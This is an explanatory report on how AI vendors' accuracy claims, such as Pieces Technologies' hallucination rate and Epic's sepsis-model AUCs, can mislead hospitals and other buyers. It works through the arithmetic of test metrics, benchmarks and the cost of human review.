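# How AI Vendors' Capability Claims Affect Deployment Risk

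## Capability claims and the decisions that rest on them

Hospitals, city governments and many other organisations buy much of the AI they use, and the vendor usually supplies the figures on how well it works. A capability claim is a vendor's statement about what a product can do or how reliably it does it. Buyers rely on these claims when they choose a product and when they decide how closely staff should monitor it.

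Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals generative AI software that summarises patients' condition and treatment. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, Pieces advertised that its product "summarizes, charts, and drafts clinical notes" for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", and that it had a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. A hallucination here is incorrect or misleading output. A hospital that buys the software must decide whether to have someone check each summary against the patient's record before anyone acts on it.

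Suppose the hospital produces 200,000 summaries a year, each takes two minutes to check, and the advertised rate is per summary. Checking them all would take about 6,700 hours. If the advertised rate is right, staff would find at most two severe errors, and a manager could reasonably assign the staff to other work. If the true rate is 1 per 1,000, they could find 200. The decision therefore depends on an error rate that the hospital did not measure.

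The Texas Attorney General concluded in 2024 that Pieces' stated error rate was likely inaccurate. The office counted at least four major Texas hospitals among the users. Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by the figure, Healthcare Dive reported. The two sides may partly be arguing over a definition. In a statement that Alder printed in *The HIPAA Journal*, Pieces pointed out that no industry-wide system exists for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk. Without one, a hospital cannot easily compare one vendor's "severe" errors with another's.

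Here, the vendor is the company that sells an AI product, whether or not it built the underlying model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the product. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the AI Act's definitions, uses "deployer" in the same sense. Its term "provider" is narrower than "vendor" and covers whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Deployment risk is the probability and severity of harm from using a product in a given setting with given safeguards. The same summarising software has a different deployment risk when a doctor reads every summary than when nobody does.

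A deployer has a calibrated belief when its estimate of a product's performance matches the observed performance. Overestimates are the more obvious danger because they can lead to weak safeguards. Underestimates are also harmful because staff may repeat work that the tool already does well, or a hospital may go without a tool that would have caught cases its staff miss.

### What a vendor can claim

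Pieces' brief advertising contains several kinds of claim. "Drafts clinical notes" describes what the product does, which buyers can often, but not always, confirm by watching it run. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) recounts how ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping to small businesses while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

The rate of 1 per 100,000 is a claim about accuracy, while "so they don't have to" is a claim about benefit, in this case saved labour. Benefit depends on much besides the software. *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation*, on how Britain's National Health Service (NHS) buys AI, says that a product's value varies with context and may become measurable only once the product is in use. Benefit claims are also easy to exaggerate. Raji and colleagues think IBM's Watson, the brand behind Watson for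 Oncology, may have handled specific tasks well while IBM sold it as a solution to health care's problems in general.

A vendor that calls its product safe goes further and claims that the remaining errors will not hurt anyone. Pieces moves towards this claim by using the word "severe" in its figure. But whether an error reaches a patient depends partly on who checks the output, which the vendor does not control. The promise of safety can also conflict with the promise of benefit, because doctors who must read every summary to make the product safe take back some of the work it was supposed to save them.

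Any of these claims can be wrong in more than one way. The policy statement on deception from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, defines a misrepresentation as an express or implied statement that is contrary to fact (FTC, 1983). The FTC also counts a literally true statement as deceptive if it omits a qualification needed to prevent a false expectation. The agency generally does not pursue puffery, which is vague, exaggerated praise that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, but the boundary is not always clear. When a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC refused to treat the phrase as puffery because it lent credence to the company's other exaggerated claims. Similarly, "highly accurate" is close to puffery on its own, but probably not when it appears next to a figure of 1 per 100,000.

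Amazon's sale of its facial recognition service, Rekognition, to police departments shows how much a missing qualification can matter. According to Raji and colleagues, the American Civil Liberties Union ran the service at its default setting and got 28 false matches between members of Congress and a database of mugshots. Amazon responded that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, but it had used 80% or 85% in its own promotion, and the advice to use a higher threshold was in manuals that users did not read. Even a true accuracy figure would not have helped a police department running the default setting if the figure held only at 99%.

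### Three measures of accuracy

A vendor can choose among several meanings of "accurate." For example, a hypothetical tool gives each of 1,000 hospital patients a risk score for a condition that 50 of them have. It raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

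Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. A nurse who answers every alert will find a sick patient about three times in ten, and the tool will miss ten sick patients.

The third measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), measures how well the scores rank patients, regardless of the threshold. Pairing each of the 50 patients who have the condition with each of the 950 who do not gives 47,500 pairs, and the AUC is the fraction of those pairs in which the sick patient has the higher score. If there are 42,750 such pairs, the AUC is 0.90. Random scores would give 0.5. Readers can't calculate the AUC from the table because the table records alerts, not scores.

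A vendor could truthfully advertise this tool as having an AUC of 0.90, even though seven in ten of its alerts are wrong. The percentage of correct answers is a worse guide than either figure, because a tool that never raised an alert would score 95%, higher than this tool's 89.5%.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. In a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 have it, the same tool would flag 8 of them along with about 99 healthy patients. Its positive predictive value would drop to about 7%, while its sensitivity and AUC would stay the same. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, which compares models that detect a form of heart disease, warns that its predictive values may not hold elsewhere because the researchers fixed the share of cases at 5%.

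A deployer planning its staffing needs the positive predictive value, and one considering dropping an existing check needs the sensitivity, but published research more reliably reports the AUC. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a review of 29 studies, found that AUC was the common summary, while measures based on sensitivity and positive predictive value appeared less consistently. A model can score low on one of these measures without scoring low on the others. Epic's sepsis model scored low on all three in the external validation cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, with an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

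These measures suit tools that flag cases. For software that writes text, like Pieces', an error rate means little until someone defines what counts as an error and how serious it is.

### From test to outcome

A capability claim starts as a test result. The vendor turns the result into a marketing figure, which its sales staff repeat to the buyer. The buyer records the figure in a procurement file, considers the file when setting safeguards, and bears the consequences.

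Whoever ran a test knows most about which cases it included, where the threshold was set, and what went wrong, but that may not be the vendor. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), an interview study of a disclosure form for AI sold to US governments, includes vendors who described themselves as integrators of other companies' systems and who lacked the full view that the form assumes. Other vendors had the knowledge but preferred to keep it to themselves, including one that said of its methods, "that's our edge."

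The marketing figure drawn from the result usually omits some of these conditions, and the sales staff who pass it on may never have known them. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. They found that sales representatives did much of the teaching about what AI could do, through demonstrations that resembled pitches. Several interviewees described vendors who gave out basic facts only when asked. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give residents wrong answers.

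The procurement file ought to fix this, but sometimes it makes things worse. When groups of NHS hospitals bought AI for reading chest scans, each group received between four and nine bids. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, found that some members of the selection panels doubted they could tell the bids apart, and that several felt overwhelmed by documents, some of them too technical to help. A city privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for performance metrics but couldn't tell whether the answers were good. Cities also had to sign the contract before they could use the product, and many purchases never produced a file because the tool was free or cost less than the threshold for review.

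Buyers who cannot evaluate a product tend to rely on the vendor's reputation. *Avoiding "shiny objects" and heeding "red flags"* (Glover, Pachamanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a US academic medical centre where staff were reassured that the vendor of a note-taking tool was probably the market leader. That purchase worked out. They had also chosen a messaging system from a vendor that was "a leader in the space", but that vendor failed to deliver much of what it had promised, and the hospital gave up on the system after two years. Two purchases are limited evidence, but market position did not predict which of these would succeed.

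The deployer knows things relevant to safeguards that the vendor does not. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), on systems that warn universities about struggling students, describes a split in which the vendor knows the training data and what the model optimises, the institution knows its students and how much advising it can offer, and the contract keeps each side's knowledge out of the other's decisions. A deployer can still choose safeguards that rely less on the vendor's figures. In the NHS programme, staff looked at the AI's reading only after they had made their own, which probably limits the harm from a wrong accuracy figure but saves less time.

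A deployer could learn more than the vendor about patient outcomes, since the patients are its own. Individual clinicians can't easily do this because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, they see alerts one patient at a time, so someone has to collect the cases and count them. Many US hospitals report doing so. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated all or most. These figures are self-reported, come from a survey that about half of the invited hospitals answered, and do not show how thorough the evaluations were.

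Economists call a market in which sellers know the quality of a product and buyers do not a "market for lemons". Some markets avoid this problem. The FTC reasons that sellers have little incentive to lie about a cheap product that customers buy often and can judge easily, since they want the customer back. Hospital AI is expensive, bought rarely and hard to judge. An executive at the medical centre worried about spending four years and $20 million on a system and then having to discard it.

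In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market of this kind. They gave 330 people recruited online a series of decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%, but a third of the lemons had the same high accuracy score as the good systems, like products that do well on a benchmark but fail in use. With four good systems and six lemons, six systems have the high score and four of them are good, so a high-scoring system is good two times in three. With one good system and nine lemons, it is good one time in four. This is the same positive predictive value calculation as for an alert, applied to a claim. A high score is weaker evidence that a product is good when more bad products can truthfully report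 the same score.

Participants who saw the scores chose better systems, though the gain was smaller where most systems were lemons. Those who were given no information used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Even people with full information handed over only about 58% of their decisions, although the best available systems were right nine times in ten. The participants were online volunteers playing for small sums, so the size of these effects may not transfer to a hospital committee, but the arithmetic of the score does.

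### Why hospitals supply most of the evidence

Raji and colleagues suggest that AI failures are most visible in health care partly because medicine already had rigorous ways of evaluating products. Hospitals also use AI widely. Chang and colleagues report that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* gives 31.5% for generative AI in the same year. Because many hospitals run the same product and keep detailed records, outsiders can test it on data from thousands of past patients.

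Much of this is missing elsewhere. Vendors in the NHS programme had to satisfy the medicines and devices regulator before they could bid, whereas the ordinary software reviews that Johnson and colleagues describe did not typically check whether a system would work on data unlike its training data. Public-sector AI also lacks standard test sets, so each vendor reports results on test sets of its own. It can also be harder to find out whether a prediction was right. A hospital usually learns whether a patient had sepsis, but Raji and colleagues argue that accurate data on when and where crimes occur does not exist, which leaves a police department with little to check a vendor's crime predictions against.

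The people using the tool also differ in whether they can overrule it. A doctor can overrule an alert, but in Idaho, where a formula set limits on disability assistance, the officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results. Error rates from hospitals are therefore a poor guide to what a city or a benefits office should expect. Outside medicine, claims probably also lose their conditions between test and purchase, and a wrong figure may well go uncorrected for longer, though the evidence for that so far is mostly interviews and individual cases.

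## How test results become overstated claims

A vendor's figure can overstate how well a product performs in use even if nobody made the figure up. Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that most researchers and policymakers assumed AI products worked and went straight to asking whether they were fair or explainable. They sorted 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, failures after deployment and failures of communication. Overstated claims count as failures of communication, but they often begin in the engineering, because a weak test misses a product's flaws and the vendor then advertises the score.

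Raji and colleagues call some evaluations deceptively constructed, including the one behind Microsoft's 2018 announcement that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as humans. Outside researchers found that the claim did not hold when they judged whole documents or used expert translators as the comparison. Intent is hard to prove from a test's design, but a buyer who needs whole contracts translated ends up with the wrong expectation either way. Raji and colleagues also cite a review of 81 non-randomised studies that compared image-reading AI with doctors. The median study used four doctors, which is weak evidence that software matches the profession.

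Outsiders can rarely trace a claim from the vendor's test to the hospital ward. Epic's sepsis model is an exception because several groups of researchers have tested it on their own patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treated early. Epic Systems sells the record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that recalculates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

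In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. It was an external validation, a test on data from a setting the developer had not used to build the product. In 38,455 past hospitalisations at their own hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis, they found an AUC of 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the hospital's alert threshold, sensitivity was 33% and specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom the tool raised no alert, was 83%.

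Those two percentages are enough to work out what the staff would have faced:

- Cases caught: 33% of 2,552, or about 842.
- Hospitalisations without sepsis: 38,455 − 2,552 = 35,903.
- False alarms: 17% of 35,903, or about 6,100.
- Positive predictive value: 842 ÷ (842 + 6,100), or about 12%.

About one alert in eight was correct, and the model missed roughly 1,700 patients with sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of hospitalisations, so a patient flagged by an alert was not quite twice as likely to have it as one picked at random.

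If Epic's AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 had held at Michigan, the model would have caught roughly 1,300 to 1,700 sepsis cases instead of 842. Its sensitivity would have been about 52% to 65% at the same specificity, compared with the 33% observed. An AUC alone does not determine a sensitivity, so these rough estimates assume that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, Michigan's AUC of 0.63 gives a sensitivity of 31%, close to the observed figure. The overstatement therefore accounts for hundreds of missed cases. Most of the false alarms would have occurred anyway because sepsis is uncommon, and the positive predictive value would still have been only about 18% to 21%. A buyer who read an AUC of 0.83 as "right 83% of the time" would have misunderstood the figure even if it had been accurate.

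### Billing codes and clinicians' suspicions

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained much of the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Hospitals and departments bill differently, and clinicians are unlikely to bill for sepsis they never recognise. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

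Singh said, fairly, that Epic's analysis was not incorrect and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. But Epic's definition is less useful to a hospital, which buys an early warning system to identify patients whose sepsis its staff have not yet recognised. Under that definition, Epic's analysis mostly tested whether the model agreed with staff who had already recognised the sepsis.

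The model's inputs made this worse. They included antibiotics, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the patient's score. If a test includes the raised score, the model gets credit for detecting sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

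Another Michigan team measured the effect in 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis (*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, University of Michigan, 2024). Using predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without 87% of the time. Using only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it did so 62% of the time. The figure fell to 53%, barely better than a coin toss, when the researchers also excluded predictions made after the first order for a blood culture, a test doctors run when they suspect a serious infection. A vendor could truthfully report any of these figures, but only the lowest measures how well the model identifies sepsis before doctors suspect an infection.

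Epic answered that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published positive effects on patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Both findings could be true, because an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion might still speed up treatment by prompting someone to act on it. But an AUC is not evidence of that benefit.

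### Epic's reply

Epic had also disputed the 2021 study. It told reporters that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration with a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can. Epic said doctors and nurses on the wards would use a higher threshold and see fewer false alarms.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also push sensitivity below 33%. It could not explain the gap between AUCs of 0.63 and 0.76, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. Michigan Medicine had itself adopted the tested threshold, which was within Epic's suggested range, so the configuration was not very hypothetical.

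Epic's better argument was that clinicians recognise many cases unaided and the model is meant to find the harder ones. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying that the study's own data showed the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The model had flagged these patients, and they had not received antibiotics in time.

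The published figures allow a check on this. The model produced alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, so staff would have had to follow up 38 of them for each of the 183 patients. Healthcare Innovation adds that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed still received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who got neither an alert nor timely treatment. Clinicians were therefore late with about 870 patients in all, and the model flagged 21% of them. It did worse on the hard cases, for which Epic said it was meant, than on sepsis in general. (Press reports said that the model found 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed, but 183 is 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis.)

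Epic also said that its model could spot patients up to four hours before a clinician would, which describes the best case. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two Texas county emergency departments, where the median alert came zero minutes before the onset of sepsis. Some alerts came many hours early and others many hours late, so a claim of "up to four hours" could be true of a tool whose typical alert gives no warning.

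Epic responded to the charge of secrecy by saying that customers could see the full formula and its accuracy measurements. Singh objected, in Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021), that the developer alone decides which tests go into such an information sheet. A hospital could have read all of Epic's documentation without learning how well the model performed on sepsis cases that nobody had billed for.

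Some of the evidence favours Epic. The company pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Such an association can reflect other changes a hospital makes when it introduces an alert, but deaths are a more important measure than AUC. When Singh and colleagues tested another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, they found it worked as well as the company claimed.

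### One successor model, many AUCs

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version used a different method, addressed the earlier criticisms, and let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients. Epic told Wong and colleagues in a video meeting that the new version had reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

This time the claim held up. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each retrained the model, and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. But hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

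Even these results exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count available, because Epic advises that the model is unreliable in that situation. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If these patients are counted as missed, the sensitivity there drops from 60% to 42%.

Two more studies of the new model show how much its AUC can change when only the evaluation method changes. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the model silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system and scored it against three standard definitions of sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine to compare scoring the model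 once per patient with scoring each prediction separately.

| Study | Choice made in the test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Medicare's definition, for hospital quality reporting | 0.94 |
| | Sepsis-3, the usual research definition | 0.89 |
| | CDC's definition, for surveillance | 0.85 |
| | Sepsis-3, only patients admitted through the emergency department | 0.75 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | One score per hospitalisation | 0.86 |
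| | Every prediction | 0.62 |
| | Every prediction, with repeat alerts muted for eight hours | 0.53 |

A vendor looking for the highest AUC would pick Medicare's definition of sepsis. But with thresholds chosen by the same rule, only 6.8% of alerts were correct under that definition, compared with 11.4% under Sepsis-3, because fewer patients met Medicare's criteria.

None of these definitions establishes when a warning is early enough. *Sepsis-3* dates onset from signs of organ damage around a suspected infection, but doctors may want to act sooner. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At two of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median correct alert came less than five hours before onset. It still came before clinicians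 there had ordered antibiotics or tests, so doctors on a ward may be slower to act than doctors reading a case description.

The drop from 0.89 to 0.75 comes from the choice of patients. In 68% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank a patient with sepsis above one with a sprained ankle, and thousands of such easy pairs raise the AUC without making the model any better at distinguishing admitted patients with sepsis from those without it. A hospital that wants to monitor its wards should plan around the lower figure.

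Differences between hospitals have a similar effect. A study of the original model at nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 encounters, found that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer, or more patients with several conditions. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* explains that sepsis may be harder to distinguish in patients who are already very ill. The new model shows the same tendency, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85 at the two systems that contributed only specialist referral centres and 0.90 and 0.92 at the other two. A vendor that happens to test at hospitals with healthier patients will get a better figure than hospitals with sicker patients can expect.

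The ratio of false to true alerts at Tufts depended on how the researchers scored the model's predictions. The model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, but researchers commonly reduce each hospitalisation to one score. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This method ignores any false alarms that patients with sepsis set off before those eight hours. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. By this method, there were six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24.

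Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, but muting lowered the AUC to 0.53 in this test, probably because a false alarm early in a stay silences a later, correct alert. Both 0.62 and 0.53 are probably too pessimistic for many hospitals, since Tufts used the model without retraining it. Studies of retrained versions found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions 4 to 12 hours ahead. But nurses respond to individual alerts, so the count of 24 false alerts is closer to their experience than the count of six.

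### Benchmarks for general-purpose models

Products that write or answer questions usually run on large language models, and vendors often base their claims about these products on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmark scores can be too high because developers train the models on huge amounts of text that may include the benchmark itself. Suppose a fifth of a test's questions were in the training data, and the model gets all of those right but only 70% of the rest. It scores 76%, but a hospital whose cases are all new should expect 70%.

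Keeping test data out of the training data is fairly simple for a sepsis model. Dutta and colleagues trained theirs on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024. It is harder for a language model whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave 3,076 medical benchmark questions to twelve models, and all twelve got the same 47% right. A question that every model gets right may be easy, or every model may have seen it before, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

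Small leads on such tests mean little. The four leading models disagreed on 445 of the questions, and when the researchers had a newer model audit the answer keys, it judged 60 of those keys wrong, outdated or ambiguous. One percentage point on these benchmarks is about 31 questions, so bad answer keys could account for all of a vendor's advertised one-point lead over a rival.

Wrong answer keys can also make a model look worse than it is. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded six physics benchmarks and found that leading models were much better at well-posed problems than their scores suggested. Errors in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited. Vendors have more reason to look for these mistakes than for ones that inflate their models' scores.

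A benchmark score is also an average, which can hide how consistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When models had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every group when given several tries, so lack of ability doesn't explain the drop. The paper concludes that ordinary benchmarks measure the upper limit of what a model can do and hide how much it can do reliably.

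The researchers' employer, Google, had little to gain from the ranking because a rival's model came first, as Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. However, the 86% should not be read as a success rate for routine office work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters less for a product that handles only text.

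Small error rates add up when a task has many parts. If a note contains twenty facts and the software gets each one right 97% of the time, with errors independent of one another, the whole note is correct only 54% of the time.

Two models with the same benchmark score can need different safeguards if their errors follow different patterns. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) proposes sorting questions by whether a model answers them correctly in every wording, in some wordings or in none. For example, one model might score 80% because it answers four-fifths of the questions correctly however they are worded and always fails on the rest, while another scores 80% because it answers each question correctly in four wordings out of five. A deployer could learn which topics the first model fails on and send those to staff. Any of the second model's answers might be wrong, so someone has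 to check them all.

Some evidence of this sensitivity to wording comes from medicine. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, ten models gave consistent answers to reworded questions between 67% and 93% of the time, though this result rests on only 15 questions. Two identical runs of one model agreed on 97% of 284 answers, so the wording probably mattered more than chance variation.

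### Products built on another company's model

Many vendors license a model instead of training one, add their own instructions, documents and interface, and sell the result. Such a vendor may sincerely believe its accuracy claims and still be unable to support them.

The figures a vendor has are usually the model developer's, and they describe the model on its own. Kelly and colleagues deliberately left out external tools so that their results would reflect only the model. A vendor's product adds to the model, and those additions can change its accuracy a great deal. *AusClinBench* reports that all ten models improved when they could search the web, to between 84% and 95%. Searching did not hurt even on questions where the easiest answer to find online was outdated or came from another country, though the researchers had expected it to. If the people who wrote the test could not predict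 the effect of adding a search tool, a vendor is unlikely to predict the effect of its own additions without measuring it. The effect can also be harmful, as with the muted sepsis alerts at Tufts, where the model itself had not changed.

The vendor often cannot check the developer's figures either. Without access to the training data, it cannot tell whether that data included the benchmark. The developer may also replace the model with a new version, and the vendor's old test results then apply to a product it no longer sells. A rate of errors per finished document, like the one Pieces advertised, cannot be calculated from a benchmark score, so someone has to read finished documents and count the errors.

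In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial that accompanied the first Michigan study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) foresaw part of this difficulty. They wanted health systems to employ data scientists who could test models locally, but warned that more complex models might make such tests impossible. Developers would then have to publish how their models performed and in what settings, or supply code and data so that others could check. One company built, tested and sold the Epic model. When a vendor licenses a model from another developer, however, the hospital's contract is with the vendor, while the developer holds much of the information the hospital would need and may never have tested the vendor's product.

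## How claims affect purchases and safeguards

A vendor's figure affects whether a deployer buys a product and, if it does, which tasks it gives the product, how much of the output its staff review, what it monitors, and how bad results must get before it stops using it. Honest information helps with all of these decisions. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, a vendor of autonomous drones was open with one city about the technology's limits, and the city changed its usage policy to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate.

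Human review is the easiest of these decisions to put into numbers, and the same numbers help with the others.

### When review pays

Reviewing an output before anyone acts on it pays when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the probability that the output contains a serious error, L is the loss if nobody catches it, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and c is the cost of one review. The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. The deployer takes p from the vendor's claim but has to estimate the other three. Contracts often cap what a vendor must pay for a failure, so the deployer may bear most of L.

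Suppose a hospital produces 200,000 summaries a year, each review costs $2 (two minutes of staff time at $60 an hour), a severe error costs $10,000 on average, and reviewers catch 80% of severe errors. Review then saves more than it costs if p, the probability that a summary contains a severe error, is above $2 ÷ ($10,000 × 0.8), or 1 in 4,000.

If the vendor's claimed severe error rate of 1 in 50,000 were correct, an average review would prevent 16 cents of loss and cost $2, so a manager who believes the claim will skip review. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the hospital has 200 severe errors a year, which cost it $2.0 million. Reviewing everything would have cost $400,000, and the 40 errors that reviewers missed would have cost another $400,000. The false claim therefore costs the hospital $1.2 million a year.

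Disbelieving a true claim also costs money. If the rate really is 1 in 50,000, the hospital has four severe errors a year, and it would spend $400,000 on reviewers to prevent $32,000 of harm.

| Annual cost of errors and review | True rate 1 in 50,000 | True rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip review | $40,000 | $2.0 million |
| Review every summary | $408,000 | $0.8 million |

Whether the hospital should buy the product can depend on the same figure. Suppose each summary saves $5 of staff time and the licence costs $300,000 a year. At the claimed rate, the hospital gains $660,000 a year without review. At 1 in 1,000, it loses $100,000 even with review and should not buy the product. But a hospital that wrongly assumes the worse rate and does not buy it gives up the $660,000.

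A manager rarely knows which rate is true. Wrongly trusting the vendor costs $1.2 million in this case, and wrongly distrusting it costs $368,000, so review is worth the money if there is more than about a 23% chance that the true rate is 1 in 1,000. A manager who thinks the vendor is probably right can therefore still have good reason to review everything.

The hospital could find out which severe-error rate is more likely by reviewing a random 5,000 summaries, which would cost only $10,000. If 1 in 1,000 summaries had a severe error, reviewers would expect to catch four, and would have only a 2% chance of finding none. If the rate were 1 in 50,000, they would have a 92% chance of finding none. The hospital could decide in advance to return to full review if reviewers find one severe error in the sample, and to end the contract if they find several.

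Whether review is worth its cost also depends on the task. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 45% of hospitals used AI to suggest billing codes in 2025 and 33% used it to summarise charts for nurse handovers. If a wrong billing code costs $100 to correct, review saves money only when more than 1 code in 40 is wrong. A handover summary that omits an allergy could cost far more than $10,000. A hospital might sensibly review every handover summary and only spot-check the codes, even if one model writes both with the same error rate.

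L is probably the hardest term to estimate. An average of $10,000 could come from many harmless errors and one death, and a hospital may want to spend more on preventing the death than the average would justify.

### Whether stated accuracy changes reliance

The arithmetic matters only if people act on the figures they receive. Experiments mostly find that they do, though the effect can be modest.

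Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,994 people online to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, subjects saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some had no information about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same model answers, so any difference between the groups came from the stated accuracy.

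Subjects who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who read 60%, 70% or no figure at all. Halfway through, all subjects saw that the model had got 80% of the first twenty cases right. The stated accuracy still had an effect after that, but a much smaller one. It explained 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%. Paying some subjects ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

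The stated figures were all true. The researchers had built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on a separate set of 500 speed daters, and then picked forty cases on which all four gave the same answers. People's trust in those answers varied with the stated score, even though the score did not describe the cases in front of them. A hospital is in much the same position when it reads a vendor's AUC measured at other hospitals.

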